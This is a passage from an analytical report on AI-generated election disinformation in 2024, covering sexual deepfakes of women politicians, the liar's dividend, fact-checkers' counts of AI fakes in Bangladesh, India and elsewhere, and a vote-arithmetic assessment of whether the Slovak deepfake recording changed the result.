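These observations come from well-placed people and describe a change in how propagandists work that a list of incidents would mostly miss, but they are still impressions. The team interviewed no propagandists in Taiwan, so its account of what the troll groups there gained from AI is inferred from the outside. It also interviewed no ordinary voters in Taiwan or India. The study shows that AI made some propaganda easier to vary, translate and hide, but not that public debate in either place became worse as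 a result.

Because they expected deepfakes, Taiwanese organisations trained people to spot AI deception, and Indian newsrooms formed special units to detect it. Daepp and colleagues think this work helped against deepfakes but drew attention away from the larger and less dramatic uses of AI.

### Sexualised fakes of women in politics

Apart from any effect on votes, the clearest harm is the use of AI to make sexual images of women politicians. On 1 July 2024, three days before the British general election, Channel 4 News reported that leading politicians were victims of deepfake pornography. According to Stockwell, many of the women said the clips had left them distressed and feeling "sick".

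The problem extends beyond Britain. International IDEA, in a study of the 2024 elections in Brazil and Mexico, found that people used AI to intensify gender-based violence in politics, and that non-consensual and demeaning content disproportionately targeted female and LGBTQIA+ candidates. Heinmaa and Schaible report that false stories frequently target women and vulnerable minorities, especially in Mexico and Pakistan, though this finding covers all falsehoods, not only sexual fakes. Police in Taiwan arrested a YouTuber in 2021 for selling pornographic deepfakes of politicians and other public figures.

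The main arguments for calm don't apply well to sexual deepfakes. Kapoor and Narayanan reason that a lie has to find an audience that wants to believe it, but a sexual fake can humiliate a woman even if every viewer knows it is fake, and a few hundred viewers in her home town may be enough. Simon and Altay reason that messages rarely change minds, but nobody makes such a video to change minds about policy. The argument that forgers had cheap alternatives to AI is also weaker here. According to Daepp and colleagues, sexual deepfakes got better as the models improved, and many of their makers work in legal grey areas where nobody enforces the rules.

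The sceptics do not deny any of this. CIVICUS quotes Altay and a colleague, Hugo Mercier, who warn that too much worry about AI swaying elections may lead people to overlook the harassment of women and minorities. They see AI-made fake nudes as gendered violence that may discourage women from taking part in politics. The two camps disagree about whether to count this as harm to elections. It makes sense to do so, because voters have fewer candidates to choose from if harassment keeps women from standing.

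It is unclear whether fakes keep women from standing for election. Stockwell says only that there "may be" a chilling effect if cases continue to emerge. Testing this would require following women who were targeted and comparing how often they stood again with how often similar women who weren't targeted did. The victims have described their own distress, so establishing it doesn't require this comparison. It would be a serious harm even if all of them stood again.

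### The liar's dividend

Politicians can also benefit from the existence of deepfakes when nobody has made one. In the 2024 American campaign, Donald Trump falsely claimed that the crowds at Kamala Harris's rallies were fake. Atlantic Council (2024) points out that this differs from the usual form of the liar's dividend, in which someone caught on tape escapes blame by calling the tape a forgery. Trump was denying evidence of his opponent's popularity, not responding to an accusation against himself.

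False claims that something is fake can hurt innocent people too. During the British campaign, a Reform UK candidate's profile picture looked AI-edited, and rumours spread that he did not exist. He was real, but he received online abuse. Stockwell blames a climate of speculation and hyperbole about AI and elections, in which such conspiracy theories can thrive.

India had a similar climate. Divyendra Singh Jadoun, the synthetic media maker, told Daepp and colleagues that every news outlet covered a deepfake of the actress Rashmika Mandanna, and that the prime minister said deepfakes should be banned. Jadoun stopped making them for a time and thought the business was finished. The publicity probably discouraged some forgers, but it also taught a very large public that a convincing video may be false, which could help a politician dismiss an embarrassing recording as fake.

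A low count of deceptive deepfakes is no evidence against this harm, which depends on how many voters have heard of deepfakes. But politicians could always claim that a photograph was doctored or a quotation invented, so the question is how much more often voters accept the excuse now. Trump made the claim in the Harris episode, but there is no evidence from that episode that he persuaded anyone who wasn't already inclined to believe him. Kapoor and Narayanan's point about demand applies to denials as much as to lies.

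### Trust in the news

Some fakes imitate journalism to seem credible. YouTube videos with AI-generated news anchors multiplied just before Taiwan's election in January 2024. A New York Times article reprinted in Oman Observer mentions voice clones of news broadcasts as well as of candidates. A viewer who learns that a presenter was AI-generated may trust the next real presenter less, which would hurt reporters who did nothing wrong.

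Debunking takes skill that most viewers lack. Eve Chiu, who heads the Taiwan FactCheck Center, said she knew that the video of the American politician endorsing a Taiwanese party was fake because a real endorsement would have caused an outcry in the international press. She could tell without a detection tool because she knew how American politics and foreign newspapers work. Several journalists told Daepp and colleagues that they wanted a quick way to verify where and when footage was recorded, so that they could prove what was genuine while a story was still developing.

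According to CIVICUS, the "deepfake election" did not happen, but cheapfakes, AI-made media and the algorithms that spread them continue to erode public trust in elections, journalism and institutions. The New York Times article makes the stronger claim that AI amplified partisan divisions and anti-government feeling, especially on the far right, which had surged in Germany, Poland and Portugal.

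Of the harms in this section, this one has the weakest evidence. CIVICUS lists AI among several causes of one trend but doesn't measure how much it contributed, and the far right was growing in several European countries before ChatGPT existed. Stockwell more cautiously reports that some users said they were confused about whether material was real. Those users chose to comment online, however, and nobody knows how many other voters felt the same.

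Some of the damage may also come from warnings about deepfakes. If officials and newspapers tell voters for a year that they can't believe their eyes, some will conclude that they can't believe the news either, even if they never see a deepfake. Stockwell asks for a balanced view of AI because too much negative speculation could itself damage confidence in election outcomes.

### Reported harm and measured harm

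The main objection to this view is that much of its evidence consists of reports of harm, which don't measure how common the harm was. A journalist who finds nine silly AI videos and one vicious one in a campaign will write about the vicious one, and researchers who build a list from news stories will then record only that one. If editors also expected a wave of deepfakes, as many did at the start of 2024, the list partly reflects that expectation.

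Findings about how AI was used in elections depend heavily on how people collect and label the cases. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking outlet, reported on a database of political deepfakes compiled by researchers at Purdue University. Most of the incidents in it were satire, and the next largest group were attempts to harm someone's reputation. IPIE's results suggest much more harmful use. In New York, university researchers at CSMaP, which published *When it Comes to Understanding AI’s Impact on Elections*, began collecting campaign material themselves with help from an association of political consultants. The researchers did so partly because they thought public accounts focused too much on the most harmful deepfakes.

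Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta (2025), in *When it comes to understanding AI’s impact on elections*, judge that the predicted catastrophe did not happen in the American election, but that data are too limited for anyone to draw firm conclusions about AI's role. Lai, Nimmo and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence*, argue that it is extremely hard to design useful policy without measuring what generative AI has materially changed.

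The objection is strong against claims about trust, which concern millions of people and need surveys over time to test, but weak against claims about sexual fakes, because victims can testify to the injury.

It also helps explain the apparent contradiction between IPIE's finding that 69 percent of incidents were "harmful" and Kapoor and Narayanan's finding that half of 78 cases were not deceptive. The figures come from different lists and measure different things. Kapoor and Narayanan judged for themselves whether the maker of each item meant to mislead, while IPIE recorded whether an incident had a harmful role, apparently as the sources presented it. An incident can be harmful without being deceptive, and the reverse is also possible.

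If both proportions held for a single list of 100 incidents, 69 would be harmful and 50 would not be deceptive. Those numbers add up to 119, so at least 19 incidents would have to be both. These could include mocking videos that no one takes for real and sexual fakes that carry an AI label, since both can still degrade their targets. Gulbrandsen and colleagues have separate categories for disinforming and defaming, which leaves room for such cases. A chatbot's wrong answer about where to vote also involves no intent to deceive, but it may cause the voter to miss the election.

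## How common AI-made falsehoods were

The 78 cases that Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed and IPIE's 215 incidents cannot show how common AI fakes were, because neither list includes a count of everything that circulated. If reporters find 30 AI fakes in a country, those could be 30 of 60 false stories that circulated there or 30 of 60,000, and finding ten more would not show which.

In a few studies, researchers measured the share of AI-made items among everything that fact-checkers debunked, or among the messages that people passed on most often. The shares were small, from about 1 percent to about 8 percent.

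### Why the lists differ in length

Some people who compiled lists of cases hoped to use them to measure prevalence. In *Spitting Images Topline Data and Findings*, the German Marshall Fund (GMF) says that one purpose of its list of 133 cases is to understand how prevalent deepfakes are. Walker, Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Merging AI Incidents Research with Political Misinformation Research*, had the same hope for the Purdue University database, but they built it from prominent cases in English-language news and social media posts, began with the United States, and left out audio. GMF's compilers admit in *Spitting Images*, the page on their list's method, that nobody could confidently record every deepfake on the internet.

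The three best-known lists follow different rules.

| List | Cases | Elections covered | What counts as a case |
|---|---|---|---|
| WIRED | 78 | Worldwide, 2024 | Political uses of AI, including parody, chatbot errors and open use by campaigns |
| GMF | 133 | Worldwide, from 1 September 2023 | AI-made images, audio and video that reached the media or fact-checkers |
| IPIE | 215 | 50 countries with competitive national elections in 2024 | Any reported political use of generative AI |

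GMF's list starts four months before 2024, partly to include the Slovak election. Its compilers left out AI-written text and grouped deepfakes that told the same story and came out at about the same time into one case. IPIE's researchers included text and also searched government statements and academic work, so their list would be longer even if all three teams had covered the same events.

Although IPIE's list is longer overall, GMF recorded 36 cases connected with the American election, while IPIE recorded 30 for the whole country. GMF also found nine times as many American cases as British ones, but differences in population and press coverage may explain much of that gap, as they may for the gaps between IPIE's country totals.

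GMF's one figure with a denominator is that 39 percent of the elections held since autumn 2023 featured what it calls a significant deepfake campaign. IPIE found at least one incident in 80 percent of the countries it covered. Both figures count elections in which somebody noticed a case, so an election with one noticed fake counts the same as an election with a hundred.

### Three deepfakes in Bangladesh

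The best count for Bangladesh comes from Rahman, Dip and colleagues (2024), in a study published by the Bangladeshi fact-checking group Fact-Watch. They collected 200 reports by four fact-checking organisations (Fact-Watch itself, AFP, Boom Bangladesh and Rumour Scanner) from 15 November 2023, when the Election Commission announced the election schedule, to polling day on 7 January 2024. After they removed duplicates, 157 items remained, most of them from Facebook. Three of the 157 (1.9 percent) were deepfake videos.

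Most of the rest was crude. Ordinary videos, often old clips of unrelated events with a new voiceover, made up 71.9 percent of the items. In a separate tally of techniques, altered images and videos accounted for 43.9 percent, thumbnails that had little to do with their videos for 24.5 percent, and real events shown out of context for 18 percent. Rahman and colleagues called the deepfakes "amateurish" and were surprised that nobody had invested more in them.

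Three deepfakes among 157 items are too few to give a precise share. If the items were a random draw from a much larger pool of falsehoods in Bangladesh, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share that were deepfakes would run from 0.4 to 5.5 percent, or from about one in 250 to one in 18. A share of 0.4 percent would produce three or more deepfakes in such a draw only about one time in forty, and a share of 5.5 percent would produce three or fewer about as rarely. Even at the upper figure, deepfakes would be a small minority of falsehoods.

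The interval accounts only for chance, but the fact-checkers chose the 157 items rather than drawing them at random. Rahman and colleagues mention a few fake audio clips on Facebook that claimed to be leaked phone calls of important politicians. The clips did not go viral, so the fact-checkers did not examine them and the study did not count them. Nobody established whether AI had made them. If the fact-checkers had examined five such clips and found that AI had made all five, the total would have been 8 of 162, or 4.9 percent, more than double the published share.

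### Fact-checks in India

India has more fact-checkers than any other country. One of them, BOOM, published 1,291 fact-checks in 2024, of which 108, a little over 8 percent, concerned AI-made falsehoods. These included 41 voice clones, 39 images and 28 deepfakes. Only 12 of the 307 fact-checks about the national election, or 3.9 percent, involved AI, so the 8 percent figure overstates AI's share of the election claims BOOM checked.

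Outside the national election, BOOM found AI in 96 of its 984 fact-checks, nearly 10 percent. Fake investment schemes were the largest group, with 14 cases, and fake health cures accounted for 12, the same number as the election. In a typical example, a doctored video seemed to show the finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, announcing a government partnership with a cryptocurrency platform. AI was about two and a half times as common in these fact-checks as in BOOM's election work, which counts against the idea that BOOM found few election fakes only because it could not recognise AI. The comparison is not conclusive, because scammers reuse the same famous faces and the same pitch, which makes their fakes easier to spot.

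Jacob (2024), in *2024 Elections Report*, analysed an earlier set of 258 BOOM election fact-checks, from March to May, and found that 12 of them, or 4.7 percent, involved AI. Nine were voice clones and three were deepfakes. BOOM went on debunking election claims for months, and the AI share fell to 3.9 percent because the total grew while the number of AI cases stayed at 12. Jacob also counted 53 items cropped, morphed or otherwise doctored, and 111 old or unrelated images and videos passed off as new, about nine times the number of AI cases.

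A much larger group of fact-checkers, the Shakti Collective, found an even smaller share. It brought together more than 300 journalists from at least 50 newsrooms during the election, with support from Google. The Forum on Information and Democracy, an international body that promotes standards for online information, reports in *Deepfakes during elections* (2024) that 2 percent of the content the collective fact-checked was AI-generated and 86 percent was visual. The same document calls deepfakes a "cornerstone" of the Indian election, which is hard to reconcile with the 2 percent figure.

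The document also gives no total. The Quint's *Fact-Checking Election Misinformation & the ‘Shakti’ of Collaboration* reports that the newsrooms distributed more than 6,000 debunks. If the 2 percent refers to those, there were about 120 AI items. But some of the 6,000 may be translations or reprints of the same fact-check, so the true number could be much smaller. BOOM and The Quint both belonged to Shakti, so Shakti's figure partly covers the same work as BOOM's and doesn't independently confirm it.

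In March 2024, a group of Indian fact-checking organisations set up the Deepfakes Analysis Unit, which ran a WhatsApp number where anyone could submit audio or video they suspected was AI-made. The unit's head, Raina (2024), reported in *Year of elections* that it had received "hundreds" of different files, not counting images, but did not give an exact number or the share that turned out to be AI. During the election, she told the Thomson Reuters Foundation that most of what people flagged had been made with simple editing, not AI.

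The other source is a forecast by Mayank Vatsa, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Jodhpur whose department built a tool for detecting deepfakes. He had prepared to process between 50,000 and 100,000 of them, but according to Jacob, the department handled 800 to 1,000 in three months, so his forecast was at least fifty times too high. The count covers only what reached one laboratory and doesn't show how common deepfakes were overall, but the comparison is useful because few people had put a number on their fears in advance.

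For comparison, VICE's *Did AI Deepfakes Change the 2024 US Election* reports that generative AI played a part in 6 percent of about 1,000 falsehoods the News Literacy Project recorded around the American presidential election. VICE also says these AI falsehoods fooled nobody, but a count of falsehoods cannot show that. Given the small numbers, the shares from Bangladesh, India and the United States are too close to show which country had the most AI fakes. For instance, the confidence interval for BOOM's 12 cases in 307 runs from about 2 to 7 percent and overlaps widely with the Bangladeshi one.

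### Viral messages on WhatsApp

Fact-checkers mainly see what is public or what people report to them. Much Indian political material spreads through private WhatsApp groups, where messages are encrypted so that even the company can't read them. Kiran Garimella, a researcher at Rutgers University, studies these groups by asking users to donate messages from them.

For their main count, published in *Nature* in 2024, Garimella and Simon Chauchard sampled about two million WhatsApp messages and picked out 1,858 that had gone viral. Fewer than two dozen of these, about 1 percent, contained AI-made content. They left text and audio out of the count. Even if the number was 23, the upper end of the confidence interval would be only about 1.9 percent, so sampling error is a much smaller problem here than in Bangladesh.

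Garimella's draft paper *Generative AI and Political Discourse* reports an earlier count, using data donated by about 400 volunteers in rural northern India who belonged to more than 1,000 groups. Of the roughly 2,000 donated items that WhatsApp had labelled "forwarded many times" between August and October 2023, all of which were examined by hand, fewer than a dozen were AI-made.

Several of those were not falsehoods. One was an inspirational video, another was erotic, and a third was a meme that mocked Gandhi's non-violence. The misleading ones included glossy images of a supposed new railway station in the city of Ayodhya and a picture of Prime Minister Modi that people shared as a natural phenomenon in Fiji. Another video showed a muscular Hindu monk saying hateful things about Muslims. The share of AI-made falsehoods among viral messages was therefore lower than the share of AI-made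 content.

Falsehoods made without AI were far more common. Garimella, Cintaqia and colleagues (2025), in *Global Patterns of Viral Content on WhatsApp*, studied 604 viral messages that 31 young men in one Indian village donated in the summer of 2023. A local fact-checker classed 26 percent of them as misinformation. The two samples differ and neither is representative, but if one viral message in four is false and one in a hundred involves AI, most false messages must have been made without it.

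The method has two weaknesses. The counted items date from at least half a year before India voted, so the count could have missed a late surge, although Garimella gave the Thomson Reuters Foundation a similar estimate, "maybe 1%", while voting was under way. The donors were also volunteers, and people who forward vicious fakes may be reluctant to hand them over.

The restriction to viral messages matters most. It suits a study of what many people saw, because WhatsApp applies the label only to messages that have passed through a chain of at least five people, but it leaves out almost everything else. Nemani and Garimella, in *Large-Scale Multimodal Content Analysis and Annotation with Vision-Language Models*, collected more than 5.5 million messages from 3,127 people in the state of Uttar Pradesh between April and September 2024, and only about 1 percent carried the label. If a party had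 sent each voter a slightly different AI-made message, none might have gone viral, and a study of viral content would have missed them.

### Meta's figure

The most quoted number comes from Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Clegg (2024), writing as the company's president of global affairs in *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections*, reported that ratings on AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1 percent of all fact-checked misinformation during major elections, including those in Bangladesh, Indonesia, India and Pakistan. He wrote that the feared risks "did not materialize in a significant way".

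This figure measures political AI content as a share of misinformation on every subject, from miracle cures to celebrity deaths. People often misread it as the share of election misinformation that AI produced. The difference is large in BOOM's data, where the 12 AI-related election items are 3.9 percent of its election fact-checks but only 0.9 percent of all its fact-checks for the year. BOOM could therefore also have truthfully said that election-related AI was "less than 1 percent" of what it debunked.

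If a tenth of the misinformation that Meta's fact-checking partners rated was about elections, politics or social topics, AI's share of that part could have been almost 10 percent. If half was, AI's share could have been at most 2 percent. Clegg does not give the proportion, the number of items or figures for individual countries, so a surge in Pakistan might not show in a total that also includes the United States and the European Union. Meta also had an interest in reporting that its defences had worked. The figure is compatible with the independent counts but adds little to them.

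### Indonesia

Indonesia has totals for false stories and lists of AI fakes, but apparently nobody has combined them to work out what share of the false stories were AI-made. Rumah Pemilu's *Disinformation Turbulence Ahead of the 2024 Elections* reports that the anti-hoax organisation Mafindo found 1,292 cases of political disinformation in 2023, twice the 644 it found in 2019. The comparison does not separate AI-made items from the rest.

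ISEAS (2024), a research institute in Singapore, reports that many deepfakes went viral during Indonesia's election campaign, including a recording in which the party chairman Surya Paloh seemed to scold the presidential candidate Anies Baswedan. This doesn't show what share of the false material in circulation was deepfakes.

The Indonesian part of the WhatsApp study by Garimella and colleagues comes closest to filling the gap. They collected 177 viral messages from 74 university students and classed 30.5 percent as misinformation, most of it about health and religion. But they had no category for AI content, and they collected the messages from March to July 2024, after the February vote. The sample was also small. If 1 percent of viral messages were made with AI, 177 messages would contain about two.

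### Fakes that the counts would miss

All the fact-checking figures depend on what fact-checkers choose to examine, and it's not obvious which way this biases the AI share. Fact-checkers may avoid recordings they can't verify, which leaves those recordings out of the count. But they also had reasons to look harder for AI. According to GIJN's *Lessons Learned from the Fact-Checking Collective That Covered India’s National Elections* (2024), one purpose of the Shakti Collective was to detect deepfakes early, and experts from the Indian Institutes of Technology supported the collective. Pratik Sinha of the Indian fact-checking site Alt News complained to the Thomson Reuters Foundation that social media companies had put their money into debunking deepfakes when hardly any were spreading misinformation. If money and attention went to AI, the published shares might overstate how much of the material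 fact-checkers could see was made with AI.

Audio is a more serious gap in the research, because forgers seem to have used it most. GMF found AI-made audio in 69 percent of its cases, more than any other medium, and three-quarters of BOOM's AI-related election items were voice clones. Yet the researchers with the best denominators have looked at audio least. Garimella and Chauchard left it out, and the Bangladeshi fact-checkers passed over the supposed phone calls.

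Audio is also hard to check. Raina reports that detection tools sometimes have trouble recognising AI-made speech, especially when the recording includes background noise or music. Her unit sent a file to outside experts only if at least three tools pointed to AI. This rule helps avoid labelling real recordings as fake, but a clone that got past most of the tools would not reach the experts.

Many people suspect that detection is even worse in local languages. Vatsa told BOOM that most deepfake research concentrates on English. Tools for Bangla or Tamil are therefore plausibly weaker, but the evidence comes mostly from practitioners' experience. A proper test would run the same detector on known clones and genuine recordings in English and in each local language, then compare the error rates.

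Nemani and Garimella asked 40 people from the areas where they had collected the WhatsApp messages to label items, with at least three people judging each one, and compared the majority verdict with labels from AI models. The models did well at recognising news and political content but were much less reliable on misinformation, hate speech and hostility over caste, partly because they missed implied meanings and cultural context. The result shows the danger of replacing fact-checkers with an automatic count. It doesn't show that deepfake detectors fail in Hindi, because the task was to judge whether a message was misleading, not whether AI had made it. The human judges did not agree very closely. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored between 0.3 and 0.5 in most categories, so even the number of falsehoods in the denominator is partly a matter of opinion.

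Language also makes convincing fakes harder to produce. Vatsa argued that a convincing deepfake in Hindi or another Indian language took money and a dedicated team, and the Forum on Information and Democracy calls India's many languages a natural barrier. A low count in a local language could therefore mean that few people made fakes or that few people caught them. The barrier may also be temporary, since 20.5 percent of BOOM's fact-checks in 2025 involved AI.

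To overturn the finding that AI was a small minority in 2024, fact-checkers would have to have missed deepfakes far more often than other falsehoods. In Bangladesh, three of the 157 items were deepfakes. If fact-checkers had caught only one deepfake in four, the true count would be 12 of 166, or about 7 percent. For deepfakes to have been as common as all other falsehoods together, fact-checkers would have to have been about fifty times better at catching ordinary fakes than deepfakes, or about twenty-five times better using BOOM's election figures. Such a gap is hard to believe for videos of famous people, which rivals and journalists have every reason to examine.

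Fact-checkers could more easily have missed AI-made text. When they debunk a rumour about polling stations, they check whether the stations closed, not whether a chatbot wrote the message. Garimella found no AI-written text in his sample and gave two possible reasons: Hindi tools were still immature, or nobody could tell the difference. The low shares from Bangladesh and India therefore apply to images and videos, less certainly to sound, and hardly at all to text.

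## Whether a fake changed an election result

AI fakes were a small share of the falsehoods fact-checkers caught, but a single fake could decide a close election if it reached enough of the right voters at the right time. People who believe this has already happened usually cite Slovakia.

### The Slovak recording

On 28 September 2023, two days before Slovaks voted, a clip lasting two minutes and thirteen seconds began to circulate. It combined still photographs of Michal Šimečka, the leader of the liberal, pro-European party Progressive Slovakia, and Monika Tódová, an investigative journalist at the newspaper Denník N, with audio of a conversation that never took place. Their voices seemed to discuss buying votes in Roma settlements and how Tódová would get her share.

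The forgery was crude. The International Press Institute, a press-freedom group, published a transcript in which Tódová asks whether her reward will be a raffle prize, and Šimečka assures her that they could talk about child pornography where they are and nobody would notice. Tódová at first thought the fake was too silly for anyone to believe, but then friends wrote to her that their college-educated colleagues believed it and were sharing it.

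Kőváry Sólymos (2023), in *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax*, traced how the clip spread. Just after noon, Štefan Harabin, a former justice minister with pro-Kremlin views, forwarded it to his Telegram channel from a hidden account called "Gabika Ha". Nobody has publicly identified the account's owner, but Harabin had forwarded posts from it 27 times before. At about three in the afternoon, Peter Marček, a former member of parliament who had visited Russian-occupied Crimea, posted the clip on his two Facebook accounts, where it reached its largest audience. It also spread through chain emails, TikTok and YouTube.

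On the same day, the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service, Sergei Naryshkin, accused the United States of trying to rig the election for Progressive Slovakia. Daniel Milo, who then ran the Slovak Interior Ministry's centre against hybrid threats, suspected Russia of making the clip but said he could not prove a connection. In January 2024 a prosecutor declined to open an investigation, so the forger remains unknown.

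The clip appeared just as the silence period began. According to The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election* (2023), the rules kept the media and the government from making specific statements about it, and officials could say only that it concerned the chairman of one of the parties. The police warned about AI-made recordings without naming anybody. Still, within an hour of Marček's post, Denník N announced that the clip was a hoax, and the news agency AFP debunked it in detail shortly before ten that night. Facebook, whose rule against manipulated media did not then cover audio, labelled Marček's post as false but left it online.

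Nobody knows how many people heard the recording. Robert Barca, who fact-checks Slovak Facebook for AFP, gave figures of more than 100,000 on Facebook and another 30,000 from one Instagram post. The Dial reports these as numbers of people, but Kőváry Sólymos, who also interviewed Barca, reports them as views, and one person can view a clip several times. Adding about 13,000 from Harabin's Telegram post gives roughly 143,000 known views in a country with 4.4 million registered voters. The total leaves out emails, private messages and closed groups, and Milo called what his centre had found "just the tip of the iceberg".

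### The claim that it swung the vote

Šimečka's Progressive Slovakia won 18.0 percent of the vote and lost to Smer, which won 22.9 percent. Smer was the party of the former prime minister Robert Fico, who had promised to end military aid to Ukraine. A week later The Times asked in a headline whether this was the first election "swung by deepfakes". Other publications presented this as fact. The line under The Dial's headline says that a digitally altered video "swung" the election, although the article itself acknowledges that there is no way to gauge the influence definitively.

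Much of the suspicion came from the exit polls. The Slovak Spectator reported on election night that the polling firm Focus had Progressive Slovakia ahead by 23.5 percent to 21.9, and a second exit poll, by the firm Median, also put it first. The party appeared to have won at ten in the evening but had lost by the morning, and people could point to a scandalous fake from two days earlier as the explanation.

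The clip doesn't explain the error in the exit polls, because Focus approached 20,000 people just after they had voted, when the clip had been circulating for two days. Anyone it had turned against Šimečka had already voted accordingly and would presumably have told Focus so. The error must come from somewhere else, such as who agreed to answer. Postal votes from Slovaks abroad cannot account for it either. Progressive Slovakia won 61.7 percent of them (Deloy 2023, *Robert Fico's Direction-Social Democracy (Smer-SD) leads the general elections in Slovakia*), so including them would have made the exit polls less accurate.

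De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, offer a better explanation: distrustful Fico supporters were unwilling to cooperate with pollsters. Dohnal's (2023) summary of the polling, *Polls by Focus, Ako, NMS and Ipsos were relatively accurate*, supports this. All the agencies underestimated Smer, apparently because some of its anti-system voters refuse to talk to them, and the exit polls were much less accurate than the ordinary polls.

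The ordinary polls are more useful evidence because pollsters finished them before the clip existed. Six firms completed their last surveys between 24 and 26 September. Smer averaged just under 20 percent and Progressive Slovakia just over 18, and Smer led in four of the six, so Fico was already the narrow favourite. Progressive Slovakia finished within half a point of its polling average. A recording implicating its leader in fraud should have cost the party votes, but there is hardly any sign that it did.

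Smer, however, finished about three points above its polling average, while the far-right party Republika fell from about 7.4 percent in the polls to 4.75 percent in the count. Dębiec (2023), in *Parliamentary elections in Slovakia*, thinks Fico won over some of Republika's potential voters by presenting the election, in its closing stages, as a straight choice between himself and Progressive Slovakia. That shift and the reluctance of Smer's voters to answer pollsters can together account for Smer's whole gain.

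The recording may still have played a part. A nationalist who heard the clip and concluded that the liberals were stealing the election might well have left a small party for the larger one that could beat them. I think this is the most plausible way the fake could have mattered, but nobody interviewed Republika's lost voters about it.

De Nadal and Jančárik put more weight on conditions that predated the fake. Websites and social media profiles had pushed pro-Kremlin stories in Slovakia since at least 2010, moving from Crimea to the pandemic to the war in Ukraine. Before the election, only 18 percent of Slovaks trusted their government, more than half believed false stories about election manipulation, and almost four in five regarded Russia as a traditional Slavic brother. The outgoing centre-right government had collapsed after months of infighting. Because all this favoured Fico, they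 find it reductive to credit his victory to two minutes of poor-quality audio.

People who already expect fraud will believe a recording of it, and De Nadal and Jančárik find it hard to imagine "more fertile ground for the deepfake". But the Slovaks most ready to believe the clip were the least likely to vote for Šimečka, so it could take few votes from him. De Nadal and Jančárik do not claim that the clip had no effect. They warn that reach on encrypted apps is hard to measure, that studies showing low consumption of misinformation often come from countries where trust in the news is higher, and that a fake has more influence when well-known politicians share it.

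Afifi argues the opposite in *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation*, claiming that the recording played a key role in bringing disenchanted voters out for Fico. Afifi acknowledges in the abstract that the analysis is "speculative and hypothetical" because data are lacking. This could have happened, because a story about fraud can send angry people to the polls without changing which party anyone supports. Ján Hargaš, who handled disinformation attacks for Progressive Slovakia, said the same of a second fake, in which Šimečka appeared to want higher taxes on beer. The official results can be used to calculate how large the effect would have had to be to change the outcome.

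### How many votes it would have taken

The official record, Štátna komisia pre voľby's *Zápisnica o výsledku volieb do Národnej rady Slovenskej republiky* (2023), shows that Smer received 681,017 of the 2,967,896 valid votes and Progressive Slovakia received 533,136, a difference of 147,881.

Suppose first that the recording persuaded Šimečka's voters to switch to Fico. Each switch takes a vote from one party and gives it to the other, changing the gap by two, so 73,941 switches would have been enough. Even if each of the 143,000 known views came from a different voter, more than half of those voters would have had to switch.

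The clip could cost Progressive Slovakia only the votes of people who had meant to vote for it. If 73,941 of them had defected, the party's support before the clip would have been about 20.5 percent. At that level of support, if the clip's audience of 143,000 had been typical of all voters, about 29,000 of them would have been Progressive Slovakia voters. Smer would still have finished first even if the clip had converted every one of them. The real audience, which gathered around Harabin and Marček, probably contained fewer.

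The missing private sharing changes this less than one might expect. The number of listeners needed is 73,941 divided by 0.205 and then by the fraction of Šimečka's voters who switched on hearing the clip:

| Share of Šimečka's voters who switch after hearing it | Listeners needed |
|---|---|
| All | 361,000 |
| Half | 723,000 |
| One in five | 1.8 million |
| One in ten | 3.6 million |

If half of the clip's viewers had switched their votes, it would have needed five times its known views to change the result. If one in five had switched, it would have needed about thirteen times its known views, an audience equal to some 60 percent of everyone who voted. If one in ten had switched, it would have needed more viewers than there were voters. Even one in ten would be far larger than the average effect in field experiments on campaign messages, which was about zero.

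Afifi's mobilising effect needs more people, since somebody who would otherwise have stayed at home adds only one vote to the gap. The clip would have had to bring out 147,882 new voters, all of them for Smer. Turnout did reach 68.5 percent, the highest in 21 years, but the increase over 2020 was less than three points, or roughly 120,000 people. Even if the clip had caused the entire increase, that would not have been enough. (Turnout might have fallen without it, of course, though nothing suggests this.)

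So the recording almost certainly did not put Fico in first place. It is harder to tell whether it put him in government, because a single party needs at least 5 percent of the vote to win seats in Slovakia, and two small parties finished very close to that threshold. Fico's coalition with the centre-left Hlas and the Slovak National Party (SNS) had 79 of the 150 seats. Applying the Slovak seat formula to slightly different vote totals gives the following results.

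| What would have had to be different | Votes | As a share of known views |
|---|---|---|
| Šimečka's party first, if the clip made its voters switch to Smer | 73,941 | 52% |
| Šimečka's party first, if the clip brought out new Smer voters | 147,882 | 103% |
| SNS below 5 percent, leaving Smer and Hlas with 73 seats | 18,601 | 13% |
| Republika above 5 percent at Smer's expense, leaving the coalition with 73 seats | 7,296 | 5% |

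The last row is a reason not to dismiss the Slovak case outright. If about 7,300 people who voted for Smer had stayed with Republika, the coalition that formed would have had no majority, and Hlas had refused to govern with Republika. We can't rule out that a clip with 143,000 known views moved that many people.

At that scale, practically anything could have decided the election, including the last television debate and Fico's choice of slogans. The clip might also have pushed angry listeners from Smer to the more radical party, making the coalition less likely. Saying that the fake "swung" the election singles out one of many small possible causes without evidence that it had any effect. The totals do rule out the popular version of the story, in which Šimečka was winning until voters heard the recording.

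### Withdrawals in Bangladesh and a boycott in Pakistan

Keeping a candidate's supporters at home takes far fewer people than a national swing, and forgers tried it in both Bangladesh and Pakistan.

The two Bangladeshi deepfakes falsely showed the independent candidates Abdullah Nahid Nigar and Beauty Begum withdrawing on the eve of the vote, each asking her supporters to back another candidate. Aman's *How disinformation played during the Bangladesh national election* describes how the forgers animated still photographs and added computer-generated voices. The wording of the two videos was very similar, and the two Facebook pages that spread them had opened on the same day, so one group probably made both.

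Nigar won in Gaibandha-1, and Begum lost in Bogura-2. These results don't show whether the videos affected the vote, because nobody knows how either woman would have done without them. Nigar may have won by less than she otherwise would have, and Begum may have been losing anyway. Some commenters under the videos wrote things like "Good news", which suggests they believed the announcements, but they may have been supporters of a rival or fake accounts. The two constituencies had about 720,000 voters between them, and there is no figure for how many saw the videos.

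A researcher could learn more by comparing polling stations. If Begum did unusually badly where the page Bornil Bogura had most of its followers, compared with similar places where it had few, it would be reasonable to suspect that the video lost her votes. Such a study would be hard to do in Bangladesh, because the opposition boycott disrupted the normal pattern of voting.

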